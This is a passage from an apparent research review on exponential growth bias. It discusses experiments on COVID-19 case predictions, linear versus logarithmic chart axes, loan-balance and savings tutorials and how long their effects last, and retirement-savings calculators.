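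The forecast group had less to work out, since the range gave them an approximate answer. Their result is evidence that people will use a credible forecast, but it is little evidence that they understood the growth. Individual answers also seem to have varied widely. The standard error for the effect of the forecast was about six times as large as for feedback, so many predictions may have been poor even though the average was good. The forecast itself could easily have been worse. Extending the last visible growth factor from day 10 would have given 2.6 million cases for day 35, nearly five times the actual number. Banerjee and Majumdar don't claim that their model was the best, and they recommend that governments leave such forecasts to experts.

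The experiment didn't end by asking people to predict a new series without feedback, so it can't show whether feedback taught them anything about compounding. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, did find a lasting effect on inflation forecasts. Their participants had been guessing too high, but those who learned the actual rate after each forecast became more accurate and stayed so after the feedback stopped. Unlike a warning, feedback reveals both the direction and the size of an error, so it can lower estimates that are too high as well as raise those that are too low.

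### Less optimism and smaller investments

The groups that made better predictions were more pessimistic about the economy. On an index of expectations for the coming year, where 100 is neutral, the baseline group averaged 100.9, the stepwise group 98.9 and the other three about 98. The baseline group expected that finding a comparable job after losing one would take 7.0 months. The stepwise group expected it to take 8.2 months, and the groups given feedback or a forecast expected between 8.6 and 9.5 months.

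Investment fell much more, from 45 cents to as little as 15. Part of that fall may have nothing to do with growth bias, because the baseline group invested only once, on day 10, for a return on day 35. Everyone else invested for five days at a time and had made three such decisions before the last one. Banerjee and Majumdar argue that taking steps could affect investment only by changing people's predictions, but this is hard to accept because the length of the investment changed too. Comparing the stepwise group with the feedback and forecast groups avoids this problem, and the latter two still invested roughly 12 to 16 cents less. The abstract of the version that Banerjee and Majumdar published in 2023 under the same title emphasises this comparison.

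The researchers did not test whether the more cautious participants invested better or ended up better off. They assume that inaccurate expectations are harmful and cite earlier work on the costs of excessive optimism.

### Did personal relevance make the difference?

Lammers and colleagues noticed that their results differed from earlier work, in which instruction had done little to reduce the bias. They suggest that people were easier to correct because the virus threatened them and their families and was constantly in the news. They cite research on Israel's hyperinflation in the early 1980s, which suggests that living through exponential growth makes people more receptive to information about it.

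This is plausible, but their experiments could not test it, since every participant answered questions about the virus. Relevance was not enough by itself. The control groups were living through the same pandemic, as were the Swiss students, most of whom still predicted too few cases when given a growth rate. At most, relevance made people more willing to use help when they got it.

Banerjee and Majumdar had a further group of about 70 people take the same steps with a plain series of numbers, 350 × 2.87^(t−1), and no mention of disease. Their predictions did not differ significantly from those of the stepwise group with COVID-19 cases at any of the five steps. This is evidence against a large effect of the topic, though the group was small, and the COVID-19 cases were in an unnamed foreign country, which is less alarming than cases at home.

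Earlier attempts to correct the bias also didn't all fail completely. Schonger and Sele, summarising previous research, found that teaching people about exponential growth or the bias had sometimes partly reduced the error and sometimes done almost nothing. A simpler explanation for the success in March 2020 is the kind of help participants received. Lammers and colleagues gave them a doubling time and, in the third experiment, intermediate dates that matched it exactly, whereas participants in the older experiments usually had to find the growth factor themselves. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same doubling time and steps to people judging a frightening quantity and people judging a dull one.

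## Experiments with tables, charts and logarithmic scales

Most readers meet a growth trend as a chart with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so 0 to 100 takes up as much height as 100 to 200. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 10 to 100 takes up as much height as 100 to 1,000. Newspapers used both for COVID-19, and researchers who compared them reached opposite conclusions about which one misleads people. Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks they gave participants, because an axis that makes one task easier can make another harder.

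### One series in three displays

Suppose a quantity doubles every week, from 100 in week 1 to 1,600 in week 5, and a reader wants to know its value in week 6. The quantity could be infections, dollars or an AI model's time horizon in minutes. The table lists each value and its height on two charts, one with a linear axis from 0 to 4,000 and one with a logarithmic axis from 100 to 10,000.

| Week | Value | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
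|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 400 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 800 | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 40% | 60% |
| 6 (to predict) | 3,200 | 80% | 75% |

A reader who sees only the numbers has to work out the rule. Dividing each value by the one before it always gives 2, so the next value is 3,200. A reader who subtracts instead finds that the last increase was 800, adds it again and gets 2,400.

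On the linear chart, the first three points lie close together near the bottom, and the reader has to imagine a curve that keeps getting steeper. Extending a straight line through the last two points gives 2,400 again.

On the logarithmic chart, the points form a straight line, so the reader can use a ruler to find the right height for week 6. The reader then has to convert that height, halfway between the labels 1,000 and 10,000, into a number. On this axis it means about 3,200, but someone who treats the space between the labels as linear will say about 5,500. Misplacing the point also causes a larger error on this chart. Placing it too high by 5% of the chart's height adds 26% to the answer, compared with 6% on the linear chart.

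### Numbers, line graphs and coloured squares

*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people predicted COVID-19 cases better from numbers than from a graph. The experiment took place in March 2020 with 334 people from 43 countries, recruited through MTurk. Each person saw an unnamed country's cases in three successive weeks, either as numbers or as a graph, and predicted the next two weeks. Everyone did this four times with real data and could earn 25 cents for a prediction within 5% of the actual count.

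The researchers scored each prediction by how much of the coming growth it missed, using logarithms of the counts. A score of 0 is a correct prediction, and 1 means predicting no growth. The average was 0.48 with the graph and 0.37 with numbers. If cases were about to rise tenfold, a score of 0.48 would mean predicting a 3.3-fold rise, and 0.37 would mean predicting a 4.3-fold rise. The bias was smaller with numbers, but about three quarters of it remained. Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average, so it can't show whether individual predictions became more accurate.

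The advantage of numbers may depend on how much other information people have. In Banerjee and Majumdar's later experiment, feedback worked about equally well whether it was given in numbers or on a graph.

A numerical display also did well in a test of learning. In *Using online compound interest tools to improve financial literacy*, Hubbard, Matthews and Samek (2016) built three interactive tools that let students change the deposit, the interest rate and the number of years. The text tool listed each year's interest and balance in columns. The linear tool drew the balance as a line on an ordinary graph. The volumetric tool drew the money as flat squares, with area showing dollars and colour showing the year the money was earned.

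The 86 American undergraduates took a test, worked through 12 problems with one of the tools, and then took a second test without it. Some wrong options were the answers that linear thinking would give. One question asked whether $200 earns more interest in ten years at 10% or in five years at 20%. A linear thinker expects $200 either way, but compounding produces about $319 at 10% and $298 at 20%.

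Students improved significantly with the text and the squares but little with the line graph, although Hubbard and colleagues had expected both graphical tools to beat the text. Students who used the text or the squares also chose the linear-thinking options less often and relied less on simple interest in their written explanations. The differences in improvement from the line-graph group remained after adjustment for earlier scores and mathematics results (P = 0.02 for text, below 0.01 for squares).

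The researchers tentatively suggest that a line graph makes the yearly increases hard to see. To find what one year added, a student has to read two points against both axes and subtract. The text tool displays that amount, and the squares show it as a separate coloured area. The result needs replication. The groups had only 24 to 34 students, and everyone in a laboratory session used the same tool, so a difference between sessions could look like a difference between tools. The second test also came immediately after the practice.

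Levy and Tasoff found that a graph can fail to help people even when it contains the answer. After their main set of questions, they gave 185 people an interactive graph beneath each further question, while 384 people answered without one. The graph plotted the growth of $100 at the relevant interest rates for as many periods as the person chose. If the question was what $100 would be worth after 20 periods at 10%, the person could read a value near $673 off the graph.

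The graph made no detectable difference to the distribution of accuracy scores (P = 0.618). Among people who had ignored compounding completely in the first set of questions, 59% of those with the graph did so again, compared with 62% of those without it. Most participants were still badly biased, and only 6% reported using an online calculator, which is evidence against Levy and Tasoff's view that anyone the graph could have helped was probably using other tools already. Many people may not have consulted the graph, perhaps because they saw no need for it.

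### Reading amounts and increases

The case against logarithmic axes is strongest when people read past data. In April 2020, Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed 2,074 Americans a chart of total US COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). They asked whether deaths had risen more in one period of about a week or in another, then asked a similar question about an invented infection, which participants could not have followed in the news.

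In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students a wider range of tasks. About half studied foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw invented daily case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one of the two axes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Task | Linear axis | Logarithmic axis | Study |
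|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 86% | 42% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| Say when daily cases rose more | 95% | 42% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| Say when real deaths rose more | 84% | 41% | Romano and colleagues |
| Say when invented deaths rose more | 92% | 10% | Romano and colleagues |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |
| Say which country's growth another will follow | 60% | 96% | Melnik-Leroy and colleagues |

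The 10% for the invented infection is worse than random guessing would produce, so the logarithmic axis must have misled people. On that axis, a rise from 100 to 200 takes up as much height as a rise from 800 to 1,600, which is eight times as large. People who read height as amount will therefore misjudge increases in a predictable direction.

Technical training did little to prevent people from misreading logarithmic axes. When the Lithuanian students read a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000, 62% of the computer science students using the logarithmic axis chose 500 instead of 300, compared with 31% of the language students. The two groups' overall results did not differ significantly. According to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' summary, Menge and colleagues found in 2018 that even professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately with linear axes.

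Melnik-Leroy and colleagues then gave the students a two-slide lesson. For the logarithmic axis, they explained that each main label was ten times the previous one and that the marks in between were unevenly spaced. The students then saw the same data with extra labels and gridlines, and could change their answers. Correct readings of the single value rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. On the question of when cases had risen more, correct answers rose from 42% in both groups to 96% among computer science students and 73% among language students.

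Nobody retook the questions without the lesson, so part of the gain may have come from seeing them a second time. The extra labels and gridlines could also have raised the scores on their own. The researchers suggest that the slides may have worked by making students pay more attention. For readers who need an amount or an increase, a linear axis is safer than a logarithmic one, and printing the number is safer still.

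### Comparing growth rates

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Students had to say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or like Finland's. The Czech outbreak was a few days behind Spain's, while Finland's was smaller. On the linear axis, the Czech and Finnish curves were both still low and looked alike, and 40% of the students chose Finland. On the logarithmic axis, the Czech curve visibly rose like Spain's, and nearly everyone correctly chose Spain.

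Logarithmic axes are designed for comparing growth rates. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* explains that the slope on such an axis measures relative change. Two quantities with the same growth rate have parallel lines even if one is a thousand times larger, and a line that bends downwards means that percentage growth is slowing. On a linear chart, the line can keep rising steeply during such a slowdown.

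The experimental evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument, because it comes from one question to a small group of students, about curves that the researchers drew with this confusion in mind. Still, few students answered wrongly, probably because they didn't need to read any numbers from the axis. A logarithmic axis is the better choice for comparing growth rates or checking whether growth has been steady.

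### Extrapolating to a number

To extrapolate from a chart, the reader has to continue the line and then read a value from it. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested the idea that a logarithmic axis helps because people can extend a straight line by eye. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report that a logarithmic scale made estimates from epidemic data significantly more accurate. The range of the vertical axis affected estimates on the linear scale but not on the logarithmic one.

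Ciccione and colleagues also found that a logarithmic axis reduced the underestimation of exponential growth in scatterplots. Participants who pointed to where the trend would go and those who gave a number both answered too low for noisy exponential data, so the error does not arise only when people convert a position into a number. People underestimated less when they saw a clean curve instead of scattered points, and when they knew more mathematics. But according to Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, people who saw a clean exponential curve on a logarithmic axis overestimated the growth.

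The Lithuanian students also overshot on the logarithmic axis when they predicted Czech cases on day 10. The correct answer was 640. On the linear axis, the average estimate was 282 among language students and 414 among computer science students. Estimates on the logarithmic axis averaged about 756 higher, or roughly 1,100. A student who marked the right height but read the axis as linear would have answered about 825, so misreading accounts for only part of the overshoot. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' conclusion that logarithmic axes are better for prediction holds only for their question about which country's growth the Czech Republic would follow. When students had to give a number, they guessed too low on the linear axis and too high on the logarithmic one, and the logarithmic error was larger in cases and about as large in proportion.

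The short lesson worked better on this question. Students with the linear axis raised their average estimates to 406 and 615, and the second is close to correct. However, these were again second attempts at the same problem.

Romano and colleagues found the opposite for prediction. They asked participants to predict total American deaths one week ahead and counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the 95% range of a statistical forecast, about 49,200 to 62,600. The actual total was 54,256. Answers were accurate 41% of the time with the linear axis and 30% of the time with the logarithmic axis, where predictions were also higher.

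This question hardly tested exponential growth bias. Deaths rose 39% that week from 39,014, or about 4.8% a day. Someone who used that daily rate but ignored compounding would have predicted about 52,200, well within the accurate range. Over so short a period, linear thinking causes little error, but misreading a logarithmic axis can cause a lot. The experiments whose results favour the logarithmic axis used steeper growth, where linear thinking is the bigger source of error.

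In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked people to predict case numbers one to ten days ahead. In one study, 266 people saw real case totals for four countries. In another, 403 people saw an invented outbreak that followed an exact exponential curve. After the researchers limited the influence of extreme answers, the logarithmic axis increased the average absolute error by about 14,000 cases in the first study and 900 in the second.

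These results are fragile. Ryan and Evers found no significant difference in either study with their preregistered tests, though they argue that those tests handled extreme answers badly and had too little statistical power. The axis also had an inconsistent effect on the direction of errors. For predictions of the next few days, it made overestimates more common with the real totals but less common with the invented outbreak. Most predictions were too low on both axes, 77% in the first study and 72% in the second.

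In the study with the invented outbreak, predictions were on average 3,406 cases too low for one day ahead and 12,725 too low for ten days ahead. Because the error was already large at one day, some participants had probably misread the current number of cases on the curve. Numeracy mattered more than the axis scale. Each additional correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with a reduction of about 1,600 cases in absolute error.

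A sensible way to extrapolate is to check on a logarithmic chart that growth has been steady, then calculate the future value from the doubling time instead of reading it off the axis. Printing the result beside the extended line removes the step where readers overshoot. None of these experiments tested this combination of chart and calculation.

### Judging how serious a situation is

There is no correct answer to how serious a trend is, so these experiments can show only whether the axis changes people's opinions. Romano and colleagues report that it does. In their adjusted results, people who saw the linear axis worried more about the health crisis than those who saw the logarithmic axis, and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed about two weeks longer. But they were less supportive of closing businesses in the first place and less willing to wear masks. The researchers suggest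 that a flattening logarithmic curve looks like the peak of a crisis that will soon pass.

However, these differences depend on the adjustment. Without it, the linear axis lengthened the preferred closure by only 2.3 days (P = 0.46) and had almost no effect on masks (P = 0.97) when the two randomly assigned groups were compared. The difference in worry was also not significant at the usual 5% level (P = 0.08). The adjustment holds constant how well people understood the graph and how accurately they predicted deaths, but the axis had changed both. The adjusted results therefore compare unusual people, who answered correctly with a logarithmic axis, with typical people, who did so with a linear one, and this undoes much of the benefit of random assignment.

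The plain comparison agrees with *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations*, a Canadian experiment in which the axis did not affect support for confinement. By contrast, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, an earlier version of Ryan and Evers's paper, reports that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous, supported fewer interventions and intended to do less themselves. In an exploratory analysis of the invented outbreak, Ryan and Evers found that more numerate people gave relatively higher ratings of danger with the logarithmic axis. That would make sense if less numerate readers interpret a straight line as modest growth.

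A display for such a judgment has to show both the current level and the speed of growth. A linear chart with labelled values shows the level, and a doubling time printed next to it gives the speed, so readers don't have to interpret a slope. If they also need to see whether growth is slowing, a second chart with a logarithmic axis can show that, with a sentence explaining that a straight line means growth by a constant percentage.

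## Training in compound growth, and how long it lasts

A doubling time or a good chart helps people only while they can see it. Training should give them a skill they can apply to later growth problems, even badly worded ones. Its value therefore depends on retention, the share of the immediate improvement that remains at a later test. Many experiments on growth bias, including Hubbard and colleagues' comparison of interactive tools, tested people only on the day of the lesson. A few researchers tested people again weeks or months later and usually found that most of the improvement had disappeared.

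### Ten minutes on loan balances

The most detailed retest comes from the 2015 experiment in which Foltice taught business students at the University of Münster to estimate how much a borrower still owes partway through a loan. The students could already calculate savings growth, but the exact formula for a loan is harder:

B = A · [1 − ((1+i)^n − 1) / ((1+i)^N − 1)]

Here A is the original loan, i the interest rate per period, N the total number of equal payments, n the number already made, and B the remaining balance. Foltice thought the formula too complicated to remember after a ten-minute lesson, so he tried practice and approximate rules instead.

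All 251 students answered eight loan questions and eight savings questions, took a tutorial, and answered the same questions again. About three weeks later they answered them a third time, with no review of the lesson and no warning that the questions would be the same. They had a calculator every time. The loans ran for 10 or 30 years at 6% or 10% interest, with half or three quarters of the term remaining.

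Each loan tutorial began with a graph of a debt that shrinks slowly at first and a warning that people tend to underestimate their outstanding balance. One group then practised on eight loans and saw the correct balance and the size of their error after each estimate. Another group learned a simple rule, which adds the yearly interest rate to the percentage of time remaining. A third group learned an extended rule, which first multiplies the interest rate by a tenth of the loan's length in years.

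The table applies both rules to a $200,000 loan at 6% over 30 years, halfway through, with yearly payments.

| Method | Estimated balance | Bias score θ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear guess | $100,000 | 1.00 |
| Simple rule (50% + 6%) | $112,000 | 0.76 |
| Extended rule (50% + 3 × 6%) | $136,000 | 0.16 |
| Exact formula | $141,000 | 0.00 |

The other students took a tutorial about savings. They served as the control group, because their tutorial taught them nothing about loans.

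### Three weeks later

Before the tutorials, the students who would learn about loans had a median bias score of 0.91, so their typical answer was nearly linear. Immediately afterwards, the median improvement was 0.57. Three weeks later it was 0.17, or 30% of the original gain. The control group's median improvement was zero both times, so repeating the questions doesn't explain the gain. At three weeks, the difference between trained and untrained students was significant only at the 10% level.

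Foltice measured improvement by how much closer each student's median score came to zero. A student whose score went from 1 (a linear answer) to −1 (an equally large overshoot) counted as no better. The gains therefore reflect greater accuracy, not just higher guesses.

Gains from practice with feedback lasted better than gains from the rules. The median improvement fell from 0.60 to 0.24 in the practice group and from 0.54 to 0.10 in the two rule groups combined. After three weeks, 83% of the practice group were still more accurate than at the start, compared with 56% of the rule groups and 50% of the control group.

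Many students had forgotten the rules. Right after the lesson, they applied their rule correctly to an average of 7.3 of the eight questions, but three weeks later to only 3.6. The average fell from 7.0 to 2.1 for the extended rule and from 7.5 to 4.7 for the simple rule. The extra multiplication in the extended rule seems to have made it much harder to remember. But the simple rule is so inaccurate that remembering it helped little. Applying it perfectly to all eight questions would still give a median score of 0.42, compared with 0.08 for the extended rule. After three weeks, the two groups' median improvements were similar, at 0.08 and 0.12.

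This inaccuracy complicates the comparison with practice. Students may remember experience better than rules, or the rules may have scored badly because they were only approximate. To check, Foltice recalculated the results as if every correctly applied rule had given the exact balance. On this measure, the rule groups' improvement fell from 0.75 to 0.28 over three weeks, while the practice group's still fell from 0.60 to 0.24. The difference between them after three weeks disappeared, and they retained almost equal shares of their improvement, 37% for the rule groups and 40% for the practice group.

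The original comparison still matters for a borrower choosing between these lessons, since an approximate rule gives an approximate balance. But the check removes most of the support for a general claim that practice lasts longer than rules. An exact rule that is easy to remember, such as doubling the amount once per doubling time, might be remembered just as long.

The results also call for caution because the practice group had only 24 students in the analysis. They averaged 13.6 minutes on their tutorial, compared with 6.4 minutes for the simple-rule group, and they started out more biased, which left them more room to improve. The simple-rule tutorial also gave misleading feedback. In one exercise, students estimated the balance on a 20-year, $100,000 loan at 12% after eight years of payments. The tutorial gave the rule's result, $72,000, as the correct answer, but the exact formula gives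 about $83,000.

The students preferred the rules to practice. When asked whether the loan questions were easier to estimate after the tutorial, those who had learned the simple rule gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 5, and those who had practised gave 3.1. An organisation that chose its training by participants' ratings would have picked the simple rule, even though the students who learned it had improved the least after three weeks.

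### The savings formula in the wrong place

Foltice excluded 109 of the 251 students from these results because they gave three or fewer possible answers to the eight loan questions in at least one of the three rounds. He counted an answer as possible if it lay between zero and the original loan. Many of the excluded students had applied a variant of the savings formula to the loans and reported balances far larger than the amount borrowed.

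With the $200,000 loan, for example, a student who remembers that money grows by a factor of (1+i)^t might multiply $200,000 by 1.06^15 and get about $479,000. The arithmetic is right, but this is what a borrower would owe after paying nothing for 15 years. It is $338,000 too high, whereas a linear guess would be only $41,000 too low. Foltice calls this habit "formulaic dependence", meaning that people rely on a formula alone "whether it makes sense intuitively or not".

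*In Equations We Trust?* (Foltice and Langer, 2017) found that people who knew the savings formula gave less biased estimates for both savings and loans, even without a calculator. But when participants had a calculator, a number of them repeatedly gave loan balances above the original loan. An earlier working paper (Foltice and Langer, 2016) attributed this mistake to people misapplying the formula they knew. The published version reports the same mistake among people who did not know the formula, so dependence on the calculator must be part of the explanation.

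This problem is conceptual, in Cordes and colleagues' terms, so a calculator doesn't remove it. A calculator may make it harder to notice, because an answer such as $479,312 looks precise. A rough guess beforehand would expose the error, since a debt can't more than double while the borrower is paying it off on schedule.

Training in compound growth should therefore cover when the formula applies as well as how to use it. The formula applies to an amount that grows by a constant percentage with nothing added or taken away. It does not apply when there are regular payments or when the growth rate changes over time.

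The exclusions also affect how far to trust the retention figures, which describe students who mostly gave possible answers and leave out the large minority whose knowledge of one formula badly misled them. Because Foltice counted impossible answers given after the tutorials as well as before, the tutorials may also have influenced who stayed in the analysis, which weakens the benefit of random assignment. When he included everyone, he found similar results for how often students applied their rules correctly. He could not repeat this check for the bias score, which can't be calculated for impossible answers.

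### A formula or an interactive spreadsheet

Business students are unusually well prepared for this kind of training. Foltice (2025), in *Exponential Growth Bias in an Inflationary World*, tested short tutorials on 354 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. He asked them how much $30,000 in savings would grow to, and how much a $30,000 car would cost after years of inflation. Both questions used the same rates and periods, so the correct answers were identical.

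Without a calculator, people's median answer for savings at 10% over 30 years was $125,000. Their median answer for the price of the car was $120,000, exactly what linear growth would give. The correct answer to both is $523,482. With a calculator, they answered 37.5% of the savings questions correctly but only 29.5% of the inflation questions. Some people who could compound savings evidently didn't see that prices grow in the same way. Failing to use a formula where it applies is the reverse of the German students' mistake.

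Foltice then gave everyone a five-to-ten-minute tutorial that explained the bias and covered savings and inflation, with a practice question on each. Half the participants learned to use a spreadsheet in which they could change the rate and the number of years and see the result. The other half learned the compound-growth formula and how to enter it on a calculator.

| Correct answers with a calculator or spreadsheet | Before | After |
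|---|---|---|
| Savings questions | 37.5% | 66.8% |
| Inflation questions | 29.5% | 61.6% |
| All questions | 33.5% | 64.0% |

Straight after a lesson on this type of question, and with the tool open, people still got about a third of the answers wrong. The two groups did not differ significantly in bias, with or without the tool. The spreadsheet group did answer more questions correctly, 68.0% compared with 60.5%, but the difference probably has more to do with the number of steps than with understanding. The spreadsheet does the compounding, whereas a person with a calculator has to add 1 to the rate, find the right key and multiply by the starting amount. The spreadsheet group also didn't make better estimates without the tool, as they should have if they had learned more about growth.

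After the tutorial, people working without any tool gave higher estimates, but it is unclear how much more accurate those estimates were. For future prices, the average bias score fell to −0.19, which means that people overestimated on average. On the 30-year question at 10%, that score corresponds to an estimate of about $712,000, which is 36% too high. The average overestimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the median score was zero.

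For savings, the average score was almost perfect, at 0.03, but the median was 0.66. At 10% over 30 years, a score of 0.66 means an estimate of about $190,000, which in dollars is still far closer to the linear answer than to the correct one. The average looks good because large overestimates cancelled out the many estimates that were still too low. Foltice doesn't report absolute errors, which would show how accurate the estimates were.

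The practice questions may explain part of the change. In the tutorial, people had just learned that $30,000 grows to $352,112 at 8% over 32 years and to $193,602 at 6% over 32 years. The test used the same starting amount over 30 years, at 5% and 10%. Someone who had just seen $352,112 for 8% would naturally guess more for 10%, even without understanding growth any better. Someone who repeated $193,602 for the 5% question would overshoot by 49%. A fairer test of understanding would use different amounts and much shorter or longer periods.

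The experiment also had no untrained control group, and participants worked at home, where they could have left the spreadsheet open after Foltice asked them to close it. The improvement with a tool is more convincing. Of the 354 participants, 188 had calculated nothing correctly before the tutorial, and afterwards this group's median score with a tool was zero. The tutorial taught many people a calculation they could not do before. Foltice did not retest them, so nobody knows how many could still do it a month later.

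### Eight months and longer

The results of a similar lesson were discouraging after eight months. In *Evaluating the Effects of a Low-Cost, Online Financial Education Program*, Clark, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,271 Americans over 45 to read a short story about compound interest, risk diversification or inflation, or to read no story. In the compound-interest story, a couple talk about the value of saving early and use the rule of 72 to work out how long an investment takes to double. It took just over two minutes to read.

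Clark and colleagues tested what people had learned with two questions. One asked them to apply the rule of 72. The other, about why early saving matters, asked them to compare two savers, one of whom had started 20 years earlier. The story raised correct answers to the rule of 72 question by 16.6 percentage points relative to the control group, from a starting level of about 32%. It had no significant effect on answers to the question about the two savers, even immediately afterward.

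After eight months, readers of the story did 3.8 points worse than the control group on the doubling question. The difference was not significant, so the story probably didn't harm anyone, but there was no sign of the original gain. The margin of error doesn't rule out a lasting benefit of up to about 5 points.

The risk diversification story had a much more lasting effect. It raised correct answers by about 18 points at first and by about 8 points after eight months, so readers kept 43–45% of the gain. Clark and colleagues suggest that not putting all your eggs in one basket is easier to remember than a rule that requires arithmetic. Consistent with this, Foltice's students forgot the rule with the extra multiplication fastest. In lessons on growth, people may remember a simple idea longest, such as that equal percentage gains get larger in absolute terms, although neither experiment tested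 this.

The best long-term result is for the savings formula itself. According to Foltice's summary, he and Langer concluded that business students could remember the formula 18 to 20 months after extensive teaching and use it with a calculator to answer simple savings questions correctly. These students had learned it as part of a degree and had probably used it in later courses, so this isn't evidence that the effects of a single lesson would last as long.

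Having learned about compounding does not guarantee less bias either. Foltice and Langer's *Exponential growth bias matters* (2018) found no significant difference in bias between first-year students and those in later years at a leading American university, although more of the later-year students said they had learned about compounding.

The table sets out what remained of each kind of training. The figures in brackets are the immediate and later improvements.

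| Training | Audience | Delay | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan practice with feedback | German business students | About 3 weeks | 40% (0.60 to 0.24 on the bias score) |
| Simple loan rule | German business students | About 3 weeks | 24% (0.33 to 0.08) |
| Extended loan rule | German business students | About 3 weeks | 14% (0.83 to 0.12) |
| Compound-interest story with the rule of 72 | Americans over 45 | 8 months | None detected (16.6 points to −3.8) |
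| Risk diversification story, for comparison | Americans over 45 | 8 months | 43–45% (about 18 points to 8) |
| Extensive teaching of the savings formula | German business students | 18–20 months | Retention possible, but no share given |
| Spreadsheet or formula tutorial | American adults | No retest | Unknown |

The lessons, audiences and measures all differ between rows, so the rows can't be read as a forgetting curve. A bias score also captures partial improvements that a right-or-wrong question misses. Still, every brief lesson on compounding lost more than half of its effect, and the students who retained the most took the follow-up test only three weeks later.

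### Teaching at the moment of decision

One response to forgetting is to teach people when they need the skill. In *Financial literacy, financial education, and downstream financial behaviors*, von der Heyde Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer (2014) propose this kind of "just-in-time" education, with each lesson tied to the specific behaviour it is meant to help. Their meta-analysis of 201 earlier studies found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behaviour. Even courses with many hours of instruction had a negligible effect on behaviour after 20 months or more.

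Later evidence on financial education is more favourable. *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors* (Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues, 2022) analysed 76 randomised experiments with more than 160,000 participants and found that programmes improved knowledge and behaviour on average. In a working-paper version, Kaiser and colleagues (2020) reported effects at least three times as large as the average in earlier work. This review and the older one conflict on how well financial education works, but less on how long the effects last, because Clark and colleagues describe the effects in the newer review as short- and medium-term. Both reviews cover all kinds of financial education, so they are only indirect evidence about growth bias.

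The main argument for just-in-time teaching of compound growth is that students do much worse a few weeks after the lesson. Of Foltice's students who were taught a rule, 87% applied it correctly to at least seven of the eight loans right after the lesson, but only 35% did three weeks later. A borrower who takes the lesson on the day of choosing a loan is like the students at the first test, while one who took it at school has had longer to forget it than the students at the second. Foltice also argues for just-in-time teaching, and adds that people are unlikely to memorise a separate formula for every financial decision they may face years later.

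Teaching borrowers when they receive a loan offer could also reduce the misuse of formulas, because the lesson can use that loan as its example and the borrower doesn't have to work out which formula applies. The students who applied the savings formula to loans had to decide for themselves whether a formula they had learned in one setting suited another.

None of these experiments compared a lesson given at the moment of a real decision with the same lesson given months earlier. The immediate retests are only a rough substitute, since the students had just practised on nearly identical questions and were not risking their own money.

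Some decisions also have no set time. Retirement saving benefits most from an early start, but a 25-year-old who underestimates compounding may not realise there is anything to decide. An employer or a bank would have to choose when to offer such people just-in-time teaching. Clark and colleagues instead recommend regular refresher lessons, which would suit people who have to judge growth repeatedly, although their experiment did not include a refresher.

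## Calculators and explanations in real savings decisions

Pension saving is a good place to test help given when people make a decision, because workers have to choose a contribution and the pension plan records it. Correcting exponential growth bias could raise or lower that contribution. A worker who learns that money grows faster than she thought sees a bigger reward for each dollar saved, but she also needs to save fewer dollars to reach her goal.

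Suppose a saver wants $500,000 after 40 years at 10% interest. In one experiment in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, most students who had a calculator added the 10% only once, to the sum of all the deposits. If she made the same mistake, she would think she had to save about $947 a month. The correct figure is about $86, so after learning it she could sensibly save much less.

### Wanting to save more

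Learning how much savings can grow seems to make people keener to save. McKenzie and Liersch asked 80 students what $200 a month would grow to over 40 years at 10%, and the median guess was about $106,000. Half of the students then read that the correct answer was about $1,168,000. They reported more motivation to save than the others, averaging 8.0 on a nine-point scale compared with 7.3. But the two groups chose the same average amount when asked how much they would like to deposit each month.

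McKenzie and Liersch also ran an online experiment with 250 employees of a large American company. The employees said whether they wanted to change the amount they saved, saw a figure for their own retirement account, and answered again. One group saw their current balances (median about $14,000), and the other saw their projected balances at age 65 (median about $265,000 in today's dollars). Interest in saving more rose among 41% of those who saw the projection and 27% of those who saw the current balance, although the average increase in interest did not differ significantly between the groups.

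This experiment measured employees' intentions to save, and the researchers did not report whether anyone changed a contribution. They acknowledge that many people who say they want to save more don't follow through. They also didn't ask what balance the employees had expected. Some may have wanted to save more because the projection was disappointingly small.

### A calculator for federal employees

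In *Are Retirement Planning Tools Substitutes or Complements to Financial Capability?*, Goda, Levy and colleagues (2023) tracked actual contributions. In December 2017, the US Office of Personnel Management emailed each of its 5,426 employees a link to an online retirement calculator. The researchers had randomly assigned half to a full version and half to an active control, a similar tool without the part being tested.

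| Feature | Full version | Active control |
|---|---|---|
| Target income in retirement | Yes | Yes |
| Projected income from pension and Social Security | Yes | Yes |
| Projected income from the employee's savings plan | Yes, with the remaining gap to the target | No, the employee had to estimate it |
| Sliders for trying out other contributions | Yes | No |
| Link and instructions for changing contributions | Yes | Yes |

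The trial therefore isolates the step that exponential growth bias should affect most, turning contributions today into income decades later.

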